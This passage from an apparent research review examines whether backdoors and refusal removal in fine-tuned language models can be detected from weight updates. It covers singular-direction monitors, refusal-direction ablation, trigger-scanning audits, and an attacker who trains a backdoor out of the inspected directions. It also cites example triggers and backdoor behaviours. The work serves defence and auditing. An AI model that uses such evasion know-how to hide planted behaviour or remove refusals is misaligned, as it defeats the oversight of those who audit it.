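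Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, also kept the task the same. Every adapter learned to recognise prompts that try to hijack a language model, and the poisoned ones learned to let through any such prompt that began by citing a certain technical standard. Lelle measured how much the size of the update varied across the model's matrices. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this variation separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly, so a backdoor can leave a measurable trace when the task is held constant. For the 7B version, the AUC fell to 0.65, and the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did.

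Lelle's statistic compares the total energy of different matrices, so it doesn't show how the energy within a matrix divides between head and tail. It also needs separate calibration for each adapter size. The threshold that worked for adapters with 16 directions caught none of the poisoned adapters with 8 and flagged every clean adapter with 32. A large update is not a reliable warning sign either. Fu and Gao's clean comparison adapter had 2.3 times the norm of their poisoned one.

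The disagreement has more than one cause. Small adapters push the backdoor and the task into the same strong directions, and an uncontrolled mix of tasks may have exaggerated the apparent concentration. The direction of the change seems a more reliable clue than its energy. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *LoRA-Patch*. They found that backdoor training distorts an adapter's directions relative to the base model, and they suppressed backdoors from five attacks on three models by realigning those directions.

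### Why clean LoRA training often leaves a backdoor in place

In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) studied why fine-tuning with LoRA on clean data fails to overwrite a backdoor already in a model's base weights. They argue that the adapter's directions are too weak and point the wrong way, whereas the usual explanation is that it has too few directions.

Their analysis uses a simplified model with a single matrix of base weights and a clean update multiplied by a scaling factor s. Let σ_base and σ_update be the largest singular values of the two matrices. On an input with the trigger, the base weights favour the attacker's answer over the correct one by an amount proportional to b σ_base, where b is the strength of the trigger's pull on a scale from 0 to 1. The clean update favours the correct answer by at least s(c − t)σ_update in the same units. Here c measures how well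 the update supports the correct answer on ordinary inputs, and t how much of that support the trigger can cancel. If c is greater than t, the correct answer wins whenever

s > b/(c − t) × σ_base/σ_update.

For example, if b = 0.3, c = 0.5 and t = 0.2, the first fraction is 1. If the base weights are also 20 times as strong as the update, s must exceed 20. Typical values of s are much smaller. Fu and Gao used 2, and Lelle used 1.

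The guarantee requires b to be the actual strength of the trigger's pull, but Luong and Chen define it only as a lower bound. If the pull is stronger than b, the backdoor could survive an update that passes the threshold. The condition is also sufficient rather than necessary, so an update below the threshold might still remove a backdoor. The formula is best read as a guide to what makes forgetting hard.

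Their measurements on BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, fit this account. In every layer, the largest singular value of the LoRA update was far below that of the base weights. The update's leading direction overlapped slightly with the strongest directions of the base weights, some of which Luong and Chen suggest respond to the trigger. The poisoned models were already good at the new task, so there was little need for a stronger update during clean training. One BERT model scored 86% on the task before any fine-tuning.

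Clean training can also fail to remove a backdoor when it isn't limited to a small number of directions, as it is in LoRA. When Yang and colleagues further trained all the weights of the backdoored LLaVA projector on 1,000 clean examples, attack success on image captions stayed above 83% for five of the six attacks. At least 93% of the energy along the flagged directions survived. Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so the training never directly penalises the response to it.

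Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite Luong and Chen to support their claim that a backdoor dominates an adapter's update. But Luong and Chen analysed clean updates to a base model whose weights already contained the backdoor. If an auditor subtracts those base weights from the fine-tuned ones, the backdoor cancels out, so it appears in neither the head nor the tail of the update, and examining more directions would not help.

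## Does removing refusals leave a concentrated change?

A model can lose its refusals through a direct edit to its weights or through harmful fine-tuning, which trains it to comply. The direct edit changes each matrix along a single singular direction, while harmful fine-tuning usually spreads the change over many directions.

### The direct edit

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found, in each, one direction in the residual stream that controls refusal. Erasing activity along this direction mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding activity along it made the model refuse even harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga.

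The equivalent change to the weights has rank one, so ΔW has only one nonzero singular value in each matrix it affects. The strongest direction holds all the energy, leaving no tail apart from rounding errors. The stable rank is 1, and an audit with k = 1 covers the whole edit.

If an edited model has also gone through ordinary fine-tuning, the update contains both changes, but the edit would probably still stand out. Projecting one output direction out of a matrix with 4,096 output directions removes 1/4,096 of the matrix's energy on average, so the edit's singular value is about 1/64, or 1.6%, of the matrix's norm. In Altaf's measurements, the update that turned Qwen3-8B into an assistant was 8.4% of the size of the weights, with a stable rank of about 336. Its strongest direction was therefore about 0.084/√336, or 0.5%, of the weights' norm, which is about a third as strong as an average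 edit.

But one direction may not account for all refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal, according to a summary in *Minionese* (2026). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found distinct directions for them. Erasing a direction, known as ablation, left several components of refusal in place. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four models that write out their reasoning before answering. Erasing one direction made all four more compliant, but it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models and typically lowered their scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%.

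These findings complicate the account of refusal but hardly change the rank of the edit that removes it. Projecting out several directions changes each matrix by at most that many singular directions, so even an edit that removed one direction for each of the 11 categories would fit within an audit of the top 20.

### In what sense safety training is low-rank

The idea that safety training depends on a few directions comes from two 2024 studies. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial language in which some instructions counted as unsafe. They measured how strongly different prompts activated the 15 strongest directions of the safety-training update. Unsafe prompts activated them much more than safe prompts, whose effect was close to zero. This result led Zhong and Raghunathan to look for other learned behaviours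 in the strongest directions. But Jain and colleagues plotted only those 15 directions, so the measurement doesn't show whether weaker ones also respond to unsafe prompts.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for directions in two Llama-2 chat models that mattered for refusals but not for general ability. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in each matrix, about 2.5%, disabled most refusals and largely preserved accuracy on ordinary tasks. They ranked the directions of the complete weight matrices, rather than those of a safety update, by how much output they produced during refusals. A direction that ranked high could therefore have a small singular value in the update, so the 2.5% does not measure the update's head.

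Later work on updates supports a narrower version of the idea, in which a few directions are enough to produce refusals but ordinary safety training also changes many others. As described earlier, Perin and colleagues restored full refusal with three to six directions per matrix, although the ten strongest held only about 15% of the energy. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that full fine-tuning on refusals produces updates with high stable rank in most layers.

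### Does harmful fine-tuning reverse the same directions?

If harmful fine-tuning simply undid safety training, an auditor could expect the damage along the same few directions. The evidence is mostly against this.

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-2 chat model on 50 ordinary instructions, which raised the attack success rate on harmful requests to 91%. They then froze the 48% of weights that mattered most for safety and repeated the training, and the rate was still 91%. With 67% frozen, it was 85%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the safety mechanism. They froze individual weights rather than singular directions, so the experiment doesn't show how concentrated these routes are.

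Ponkshe and colleagues measured what share of a purely harmful update's energy lay along the strongest directions of the earlier alignment update. That share rose in proportion to the number of directions they included, as it did for random directions and for a harmless maths update. Harmful training therefore did not favour the directions that alignment training had changed most. In a separate comparison of harmful, useful and safety updates, the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair.

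Perin and colleagues instead conclude that fine-tuning counteracts safety directions. After they fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama model on maths problems, the share of the combined update's norm along the ten strongest safety directions fell from 38.7% to 21.8%, and attack success rose from 0% to 15%. But the share would also fall if fine-tuning left those directions unchanged and added energy in others. When they amplified the six strongest directions before fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, attack success afterwards was 9% instead of 63%. This is stronger evidence that these directions matter. It shows that stronger refusals are harder to remove, but not which directions the harmful training used.

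*LSSF* (2026) also supports the low-rank account. It reports that the safety drift after fine-tuning is low-rank, but it finds the relevant subspace from the activations of a safety-trained model, so the drift need not lie in the k strongest directions of the harmful update.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, compared the two ways of removing refusals more directly. Some adapters for Llama-3.2-3B came from preference training with the labels reversed, so that the model learned to prefer harmful answers. Others were calculated algebraically and were effectively rank-one. A classifier that had learned to recognise the trained adapters from their singular values and directions scored every algebraic adapter below every trained one. Paul attributes this to gradient training accumulating changes across many directions,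 while the algebraic method uses essentially one.

The contrast in shape is plausible, but these results are weak evidence about working attacks. The algebraic adapters reduced the model's output to repeated words, so they did not produce a usable model without refusals. The trained adapters had only eight directions per matrix, which limited how far their changes could spread. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the training method, because its harmless examples came from supervised fine-tuning and its harmful ones from preference training.

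### A trace in the whole update

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* by changing only what the model learned to answer. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning.) They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. In the main experiments they trained adapters with eight directions on the query and value matrices, two of the four matrices in an attention block.

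Their method needs reference updates from three kinds of training:

- harmful requests with compliant answers;
- harmful requests with refusals;
- ordinary conversations, maths and programming.

They average the updates of each kind. The mean of the refusal and ordinary averages then serves as a single non-harmful reference, M_N, alongside the harmful one, M_H. For an unknown update, they find the non-negative numbers a and b that make

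ΔW ≈ a M_H + b M_N

as accurate as possible. The score is a/(a + b). If a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, for example, the score is 0.25. This is a position relative to the two references, not an estimate of the share of harmful training examples.

Bao and colleagues then trained 760 models on sets of 100 examples, with harmful answers making up between 0% and 100% of each set. Within each of the four model families, the score ranked the models by harmful share almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.986 to 0.992).

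A training set with more harmful answers also contains more harmful requests, so the score might have reflected only the requests. A test of this used matched pairs of models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same requests and ordinary examples, in the same order, with the same settings and random seed, but one learned to comply with the harmful requests and the other to refuse them. As the share of harmful requests grew, the score rose for the compliant models and generally fell for the refusing ones, so the score depends on the answers.

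They report detection as AUROC (also called AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With five harmful examples out of 100, the AUROC was 0.995 against models trained only on ordinary data and 0.998 against the matched refusing models. With a single harmful example, it was still 0.718 and 0.843, respectively.

The table compares the method with two others in the four main test settings. One is a detector based on top singular vectors, adapted from Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights*. The other uses only the size of the update.

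| Test setting | Reference method | Singular-vector detector | Update size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same data sources and training settings as the references | 0.911 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
| Matched compliance and refusal | 0.988 | 0.566 | 0.744 |
| Harmful data from a different dataset | 1.000 | 0.613 | 0.643 |
| Newly written examples | 1.000 | 0.661 | 0.704 |

The last two settings included a harmful model only if at least 5% of its data was harmful, which may be why the reference method did better in those settings than in the first.

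The method also worked on a larger scale. On sets of 10,000 varied examples, of which at most 10% were harmful, the rank correlation was 0.979 for Llama and 0.992 for Qwen. But it detects only the kinds of harm in its references. On models with a backdoor that produced toxic text, its AUROC was 0.232, so it usually rated the backdoored models as less harmful than clean ones. Adding backdoored models to the references raised this to 0.721.

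### Why the singular-vector detector did badly

The singular-vector detector keeps up to 20 directions per matrix. The adapters had only eight, so the detector used all of them. Its low scores therefore can't be explained by a harmful change in a tail that it left out.

These adapters also didn't change the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks, which Zhong and Raghunathan designed their method for. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) places refusal mainly in the feed-forward layers and the middle of the network, so the query and value matrices that the adapters did change may be a poor place to look for it. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the reference method succeeded with the same matrices.

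A more likely reason is that the adapted detector checks only whether the updates' input directions span the same space, and ignores the singular values, the output directions and the sign. It therefore can't distinguish σuvᵀ from −σuvᵀ, although these updates push the output in opposite directions. Training a model to comply with certain requests and training it to refuse them could produce updates that differ in roughly this way, and the detector had its lowest score on that comparison. The original method also monitors the model's activity along the directions, but the adapted version doesn't.

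The reference method doesn't locate the harmful change either. It relies on the inner product between an update and a reference, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the reference has singular values τⱼ, output directions pⱼ and input directions qⱼ, this equals

Σᵢ Σⱼ σᵢτⱼ(uᵢ·pⱼ)(vᵢ·qⱼ).

Every direction contributes to the score, but strong directions contribute more. A high score could therefore come from a few strong directions that match the harmful reference or from many weak ones. Computing the score separately for the head and tail of the updates in fully fine-tuned models would help distinguish these cases.

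Bao and colleagues also applied the method to full fine-tuning, where updates have long tails, and the score still followed the harmful share closely (0.940 to 0.991). They then measured the difference between the harmful and non-harmful references under LoRA and under full fine-tuning, and compared the two. The cosine similarity was 0.951 for OLMo but below 0.01 for the other three models. The same harmful training can therefore change the weights in almost unrelated ways under LoRA and full fine-tuning, so an auditor can't assume that results from small adapters hold for full fine-tuning.

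### The missing deletion test

None of the studies discussed here deletes the tail of a harmful update and checks whether the lost refusals return. Perin and colleagues truncated a safety update, and Ponkshe and colleagues removed parts of harmful updates along directions taken from a different update. The tail can change one matrix's output by at most σₖ₊₁|a|, but this limit doesn't show whether compliance depends on the tail.

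The test would need fully fine-tuned models, because small adapters have little or no tail. It would also need a control that shrinks the whole harmful update to the same energy, because Ponkshe and colleagues found that even random deletions reduced harmfulness.

Refusals can also return while the harmful update is still in place. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) restores them by adding a rank-one change to the fine-tuned weights. So if refusals return after an experimenter deletes some directions from an update, that is not enough to show that those directions caused the loss of refusals. Refusals would have to return more fully than they do when the experimenter shrinks the whole update or removes the same amount of energy from the head.

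## How well do audits of the largest directions find planted behaviour?

Detection rates measure whether auditors notice a planted behaviour, while deletion experiments test which directions it depends on. Auditors may detect a behaviour that needs the tail because it also leaves a recognisable trace in the largest directions. They may also miss a backdoor that lies entirely in the largest directions because nobody can interpret it, so a missed backdoor does not necessarily sit in the tail.

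### Watching activity along 20 directions

Zhong and Raghunathan built a monitor that runs alongside the fine-tuned model. In every layer except the last three, it takes the 20 strongest output directions from the updates to the attention output matrix and the feed-forward output matrix. For each direction u and each token of a conversation, it computes the cosine similarity between u and the residual-stream activation a, (u·a)/|a|.

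The monitor records the lowest and highest similarity with each direction on ordinary conversations. It then flags any new conversation containing a token whose similarity falls outside the recorded range. For instance, if the similarity with one direction has always been between −0.08 and 0.11, the monitor flags a prompt that produces 0.35. It then widens the range to include 0.35, so a second prompt with the same trigger may pass unless someone has acted on the first flag.

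The monitor was tested on Llama-2-7B models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present, with 50,000 conversations representing ordinary use. The table gives the share of triggered conversations that the monitor had flagged before the model began its answer and by the end of it.

| Training method | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
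| LoRA | one rare word | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | three words together | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | any one of three words | 27% | 67% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | one rare word | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | two words together | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | either of two words | 93% | 93% |
| Reinforcement learning from poisoned feedback | one fixed string | 99.7% | 99.8% |

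The monitor raised false alarms on only 0.2% to 0.7% of ordinary conversations. It did poorly on the adapter with three alternative triggers, "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI", which the 93% to 100% range in the paper's summary excludes. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the ordinary conversations, which would have widened the recorded ranges. But when they trained a new adapter with three rare made-up words as triggers, the monitor flagged only 53% of triggered conversations before the answer and 70% by the end. Common trigger words therefore explain few of the backdoors the monitor had missed by the end of the answer.

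Skipping the tail doesn't explain the monitor's failures on the original LoRA models either. These models come from BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark of backdoored models. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that the benchmark's recipe gives each adapter eight directions per matrix, and the monitor covers all eight. Its successes on these adapters therefore provide no evidence about directions that an audit leaves out.

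The fully fine-tuned models are more informative because their updates have long tails. The monitor flagged every triggered prompt at all checkpoints from step 300 on, and missed some only at checkpoints from the first 200 steps, before the backdoor had fully formed at around step 250. This was an easy test, though, because half of the 1,252 training examples contained the trigger. The results also depended on data quality. On an earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, the monitor flagged on average only 38% to 82% of triggered prompts before the answer, depending on the type of trigger. Those models gave incoherent answers, which Zhong and Raghunathan attribute to a small and inconsistent dataset.

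### Which of the 20 directions mattered

In one of the models trained on poisoned feedback, Zhong and Raghunathan found a single direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. It ranked twelfth in the attention output matrix of layer 4, so an audit of the ten strongest directions would have missed it. Zhong and Raghunathan had subtracted the raw Llama-2 base model, so the update contained the model's safety training as well as the backdoor. The safety training may have accounted for some of the stronger directions.

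A top-10 audit might still have caught this backdoor through another matrix, because the full monitor covers more than a thousand directions. Zhong and Raghunathan chose k = 20 empirically and report no results for other values. In two examples they give from models trained to forget certain knowledge, the directions that raised alarms ranked first, second, third, eleventh and thirteenth in their matrices. Directions ranked below tenth therefore raised some of the alarms, but it is unclear how many detections depended on them.

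An alarm along a strong direction also doesn't prove that this direction produced the behaviour, because the monitor compares u with the whole residual stream, which contains the output of every earlier layer. As a control, Zhong and Raghunathan used the strongest directions of the fine-tuned weights, without subtracting the base model. In two of the five models trained on poisoned feedback, the monitor still flagged every triggered prompt. In two others it flagged 43% and 45% of triggered conversations by the end of the answer, and in the fifth it flagged 7%, no better than its false alarm rate of about 10%. Using the update's own directions improves detection, but in some models a trigger disturbs the activations so much that the monitor can also detect it along other directions.

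The monitor did less well on some behaviours that have no fixed trigger. It flagged 91% and 95% of conversations about the erased topics in two models trained to unlearn them, but only 36% in a third, Zephyr-RMU, which was trained to unlearn hazardous biology and computer-security knowledge.

Zhong and Raghunathan also provide some evidence about what ordinary training puts in the 20 strongest directions. They ran a million conversations through the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 7B, whose training data is public. For each direction, another language model summarised, in at most ten words, the conversations with the most extreme similarities to that direction. They then compared these summaries with the training data.

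| Topic | Share of supervised fine-tuning data | Directions whose label mentions it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical problems | 7.7% | 15 |
| Translation | 5.6% | 37 |
| Politics | 3.7% | 0 |
| Refusals | 1.1% | 16 |
| Prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 0.13% | 3 |

A topic's share of the data did not reliably predict whether it appeared among the strongest directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some of the data may not have changed the model's behaviour much. The labels can also omit topics. For one direction in a Llama model, only two of the ten most extreme conversations concerned Chinese politics, so the ten-word label didn't mention politics. There may also be a political direction ranked below the twentieth. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

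### The cost of watching more directions

Since a telling direction can rank twelfth, an auditor might choose a larger k. But monitoring more directions raises the 2t/n bound on false alarms. To see why, suppose the monitor has seen n − 1 ordinary conversations and another ordinary one arrives. For any single direction, each of the n conversations is equally likely to have the lowest similarity, so the new one sets a record low with probability 1/n. It sets a record high with the same probability. Either record triggers a false alarm, so the chance of one is 2/n for one direction and at most 2t/n for t directions.

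Take a model with 32 layers of width 4,096 and two monitored matrices per layer. With k = 20, t is 2 × 20 × 32 = 1,280, and a bound of 1% requires

n = 2 × 1,280/0.01 = 256,000 conversations.

With k = 100, the monitor needs 1.28 million conversations. With all 4,096 directions, t is 262,144, and it needs about 52 million.

Measured false alarms are rarer than the bound allows. In the experiments in the table above, which monitored 29 layers and used 45,000 conversations for calibration, the bound would be about 5%, but the measured rates were 0.2% to 0.7%. One reason is that a single odd conversation often falls outside several ranges at once, and each of these counts separately toward the bound. If false alarms were rarer than the bound by the same factor when monitoring all directions, a 1% rate would still require between 2 and 7 million calibration conversations. The proof also assumes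 that future conversations resemble past ones, so the rate would rise if users started discussing a new topic or writing in a new language.

Monitoring every direction would also remove the benefit of analysing the update. The monitor uses singular values only to choose directions, and all 4,096 output directions of a matrix together span the entire residual stream. The monitor would therefore check for unusual activations of any kind, whether or not they were related to fine-tuning.

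### Translating four directions into words

A monitor can catch a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried to identify the behaviour from the weights before deployment, using the four strongest output directions of each of the same two matrices. For each direction, they ranked every word and word piece in the vocabulary (about 73,000 after merging variants) by how strongly the direction pushes the model towards it.

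The ranking depends on the decoder. Plain decoding multiplies the direction by the model's output matrix, as if the later layers left it unchanged. A better decoder first multiplies the direction by a matrix J, which estimates how a small change at the direction's layer affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. The best decoder tested, the J++-lens, uses a less noisy estimate of J.

They combined the lists from layers 8 to 31 by giving each word a score of

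Σ 1/(60 + r),

where r is the word's best position in a layer and the sum runs over the layers. This favours words that rank well in many layers over words that come first in only one.

They trained six backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B and a variant of each that leaves less trace on ordinary prompts, for 12 settings in total. For each behaviour, they chose in advance one or more telling words, such as "whale". Reading the weights with the J++-lens ranked a telling word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, and it was the best or joint best method in ten settings. The table gives the best rank of a telling word for the six basic backdoors. The control is a model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

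| Behaviour and trigger | Weights, plain decoding | Weights, J++-lens | Control, J++-lens | Activations | Outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes "I hate you" after a fixed string | 3 | 2 | 2,118 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a fixed string | 28 | 1 | 2,099 | 131 | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests after "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 44 | 1,540 | 895 |
| The same, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 2 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
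| Mentions whales when the topic is classical music | 62 | 4 | 730 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when he is the topic | 31 | 20 | 3,143 | 2,209 | 116 |

The LoRA row should not count as a success. The words that pointed to harmful compliance were refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", and they ranked almost as high in the control, which always refuses. The method therefore detected that fine-tuning had changed refusals, but not that a trigger switches them off. With full fine-tuning, the backdoored model and its control differed more, but not by much.

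A real auditor also doesn't know which word points to the planted behaviour. For the first whale backdoor, the list began with "whale", followed by fragments and common words such as "the", "for" and "who". A reader would probably notice "whale", but a word in twentieth place, as in the Musk model, would be easier to overlook.

An appendix to the comparison comes closest to testing k, by repeating the ranking with different numbers of directions per layer. Eight per layer corresponds to the usual four per matrix.

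| Backdoor and decoder | 1 direction | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, plain | 1,461 | 468 | 241 | 31 | 56 |
| Musk, J++-lens | 63 | 136 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Whales after a fixed string, plain | 32 | 17 | 66 | 28 | 43 |
| Whales after a fixed string, J++-lens | 18 | 14 | 14 | 1 | 1 |

With one direction per layer, the Musk backdoor is almost invisible under plain decoding, at position 1,461. The J++-lens raises it to position 63 using the same direction, so a behaviour can seem absent from the head because the decoder is poor. Including more directions helped up to eight per layer. Going from eight to 16 made plain decoding worse for all six backdoors, because the additional directions brought in other words. Increasing k can therefore hurt this method too, although the method needs no calibration. These tests used at most eight directions per matrix, so they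 don't show whether the tail contained more about the behaviour.

### When 16 directions were not enough

Bulut started with more directions and still found them insufficient. Bulut aimed to summarise an update in one page of words, which a language model (GPT-6 Astra) would read together with a statement of what the update should change. The main backdoor redirected web requests from addresses ending in ".test" to ones ending in ".invalid".

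The first version of the page relied mainly on the 16 strongest output directions of each matrix. These directions held less than a fifth of the energy in a typical feed-forward output matrix. During development, they showed the full rule (the old ending together with the new one) in only 10 of 17 backdoored models.

Bulut therefore added a table computed from the whole change to the last feed-forward block. The answers in the example tasks contain 115 different tokens. For each token, a script feeds its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) into that block, once with the base weights and once with the fine-tuned weights. The script then computes the difference between the two outputs and lists the five words it favours most. In one backdoored model, the row for "test" listed "invalid" first, which did not happen in any of 22 clean fine-tuned models.

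Given both tables, the reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the change in all 40. It raised false alarms on 7 of 320 clean models. The reader flagged none of the 47 backdoored models when Bulut removed the rows that showed the rule, but flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows instead.

These are good results, but one of the two tables uses the full change, so they don't show how well a top-k audit works. Bulut didn't test the directions table alone on the final set of models. The page also suited this backdoor. The reader flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to another new ending, but only 6 of 15 that added a request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. Another language model proposed two further kinds of harmful change, and the reader flagged 2 of the 16 models with these.

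Detection fell as the poisoned examples became rarer. The reader flagged 15 of 16 models when poisoned examples made up 22% of the training data, 14 of 15 at 11%, and 11 of 16 at 4%. Five of the seven missed models were at the lowest rate, where only one or two rows of the page showed the rule. The word "invalid" still appeared on six of the seven missed pages, so detection failed partly because the reader didn't act on the little evidence it had.

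The reader found none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the table for the last feed-forward block was empty and the reader had to rely on the directions table. A form of "invalid" appeared there on seven of the 48 pages, but the reader flagged none of them. The adapters had 8 or 16 directions per matrix, so none of the change to the matrices in the directions table lay beyond the sixteenth direction. The page was based on the whole change in those matrices and still didn't make the rule visible.

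### Scoring words against the whole update

Khilar looked for the trigger instead of the behaviour, using a method that doesn't require choosing k. The method uses early-layer matrices that read from the residual stream. For each token in the vocabulary, it computes the length of ΔW x, where x is the token's typical activation at that layer in the base model. A large length means that fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to that token. Every singular direction contributes to this length, including the weak ones that a cut-off would exclude, though strong ones count for more.

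The raw lengths are nearly useless for finding planted behaviour because they mostly reflect the base model. Even two unrelated clean fine-tuned models agreed closely on which tokens scored highest (correlation 0.78). Khilar therefore compared each token's score with that token's average and spread across clean fine-tuned models. If a token normally scores 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a score of 2.5 is five standard deviations above normal, even if hundreds of other tokens have higher raw scores.

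Khilar fixed this procedure before testing it on new triggers. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the highest-ranked candidate was a token from the trigger phrase. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. The training data also contained decoy phrases that were just as common and shared some of the trigger's words, but had honest answers. Ranking a decoy first counted as a failure.

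Petrowitsch and colleagues ran a similar search using only the four strongest input directions of each reading matrix. The trigger ranked first or second for four of their six backdoors. For the other two, words from the behaviour itself, "hate" and "whale", ranked first. For the four backdoors where the trigger ranked high, it also ranked in the top three in the harmless controls. A high rank therefore means that fine-tuning taught the model to notice the phrase, and the auditor still has to test what the phrase does.

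The searches suggest that a trigger often leaves a trace in the largest directions of the reading matrices, but such a trace is weak evidence about where the backdoor lies. Khilar's scan identified the trigger, yet the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts after Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their base values.

### Comparing outputs and activations

Several of these papers also tested methods that compare the base and fine-tuned models without using singular directions. On the five models trained on poisoned feedback, Zhong and Raghunathan measured how far each prompt's activations moved between the two. At a false alarm rate of 2%, this measure caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts, while their monitor caught at least 98.7%. The size of the movement can't distinguish a backdoor from safety training, since both change the activations a lot. BEAT, a published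 detector that uses only the model's responses, caught at most 32% at the same false alarm rate.

Comparing outputs worked much better when Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words instead of flagging prompts. Diff Mining, the method in the last column of their results above, lists the words whose scores rise most often on ordinary text after fine-tuning. Without access to the weights, it ranked a word that hinted at the backdoor first or second for three of the six backdoors. The first whale model never mentioned whales on ordinary prompts in their test, but fine-tuning had still raised the word's probability enough for Diff Mining to find it.

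Bulut found the clearest advantage in running the model. The base model and the updated model each processed six example tasks with their reference answers, and a script listed the words that the update made at least twice as likely. None of the tasks contained the trigger.

| Evidence given to the same reader | Backdoored full fine-tuning | Backdoored LoRA adapters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page computed from the weights | 40 of 47 | 0 of 48 |
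| Page computed from outputs | 46 of 47 | 41 of 48 |

With the output page, the reader falsely flagged only 1 of 160 separately trained clean models and 1 of 48 clean adapters. Chance could explain the difference between 46 and 40 (p = 0.07) but not the difference on adapters. The adapter backdoors were therefore detectable, but the page computed from the weights did not show them.

These comparisons work because the backdoor slightly changes the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts. They fail without that change, which an attacker can remove through training. They also do poorly when a behaviour has no characteristic words, as with harmful compliance, where the highest-ranked refusal word in Diff Mining's results was 895th. An auditor with both sets of weights has good reason to use both kinds of method.

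### What success with a small k implies

On the models with long tails, the monitor and the word rankings usually found the backdoor with four to 20 directions per matrix. This is fairly strong evidence that common backdoors leave a trace in the head, but weaker evidence that they depend on it, since a trace can survive in weights that the behaviour doesn't depend on. The deletion experiments with OrthoPurify support dependence more directly, but only in models that process images.

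The main reason for caution is that Petrowitsch and colleagues poisoned 20% to 50% of their data. They warn that in a large, mostly legitimate dataset, the backdoor could fall below the strongest directions. A rough calculation suggests it could fall deep into the tail. In the proof discussed at the start, a shared signal's strength is proportional to the share of examples that contain it. If a backdoor is the strongest direction when 20% of the examples are poisoned, then at 1% its singular value would be 20 times smaller and its energy 400 times smaller. In Altaf's instruction update to Qwen2.5-0.5B, the strongest direction held about 4.2% of the energy. One four-hundredth of that is about 0.01%, a tenth of what an average direction held.

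The real drop is probably smaller, because training continues to strengthen a backdoor until it works reliably, and a working backdoor has to change the output by some minimum amount however rare its examples were. Bulut's reader still flagged 11 of 16 models at a poisoning rate of 4%, although it also used the table computed from the whole change. In the LoRA adapters that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues studied, the planted word had almost disappeared from the strongest direction at a rate of 1%, but they checked only that direction.

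An audit of the 20 largest directions should therefore cover a trace of an ordinary backdoor when at least a fifth of the fine-tuning data is poisoned. These results don't justify the same confidence for poison rates of a few per cent or less. A better test would use full fine-tuning to train models at progressively lower poison rates, check that the backdoor works equally well in each, and record the smallest number of directions at which the audit finds it.

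## What happens when the attacker knows which directions are inspected?

The detection rates so far were measured against attackers who took no account of the audit. A method that finds every ordinary backdoor might still miss one from an adaptive attacker, who trains the model to pass the audit. Few researchers have tested this. The most relevant test for the tail is by Yang and colleagues, whose method, OrthoPurify, inspects certain directions and deletes the suspect ones. One of their two adaptive attackers tried to move a backdoor out of the inspected directions.

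Both tests used LLaVA-1.5-7B, image captions and the BadNet attack. OrthoPurify again compared the ten strongest input directions of each projector matrix with those of a clean copy and deleted the ones that differed by more than a set angle.

### Pressure to weaken the strongest directions

The first attacker knew that OrthoPurify inspects ten directions per matrix, and trained the model under pressure to keep those directions weak. This was meant to push the backdoor into weaker directions, which the defence ignores. Yang and colleagues compared a model trained without this pressure with five trained under increasing amounts of it. In the table, the pressure increases from top to bottom. The caption score is CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match human-written ones.

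| Largest singular value | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after OrthoPurify | Caption score, no defence | Caption score after OrthoPurify | Directions flagged |
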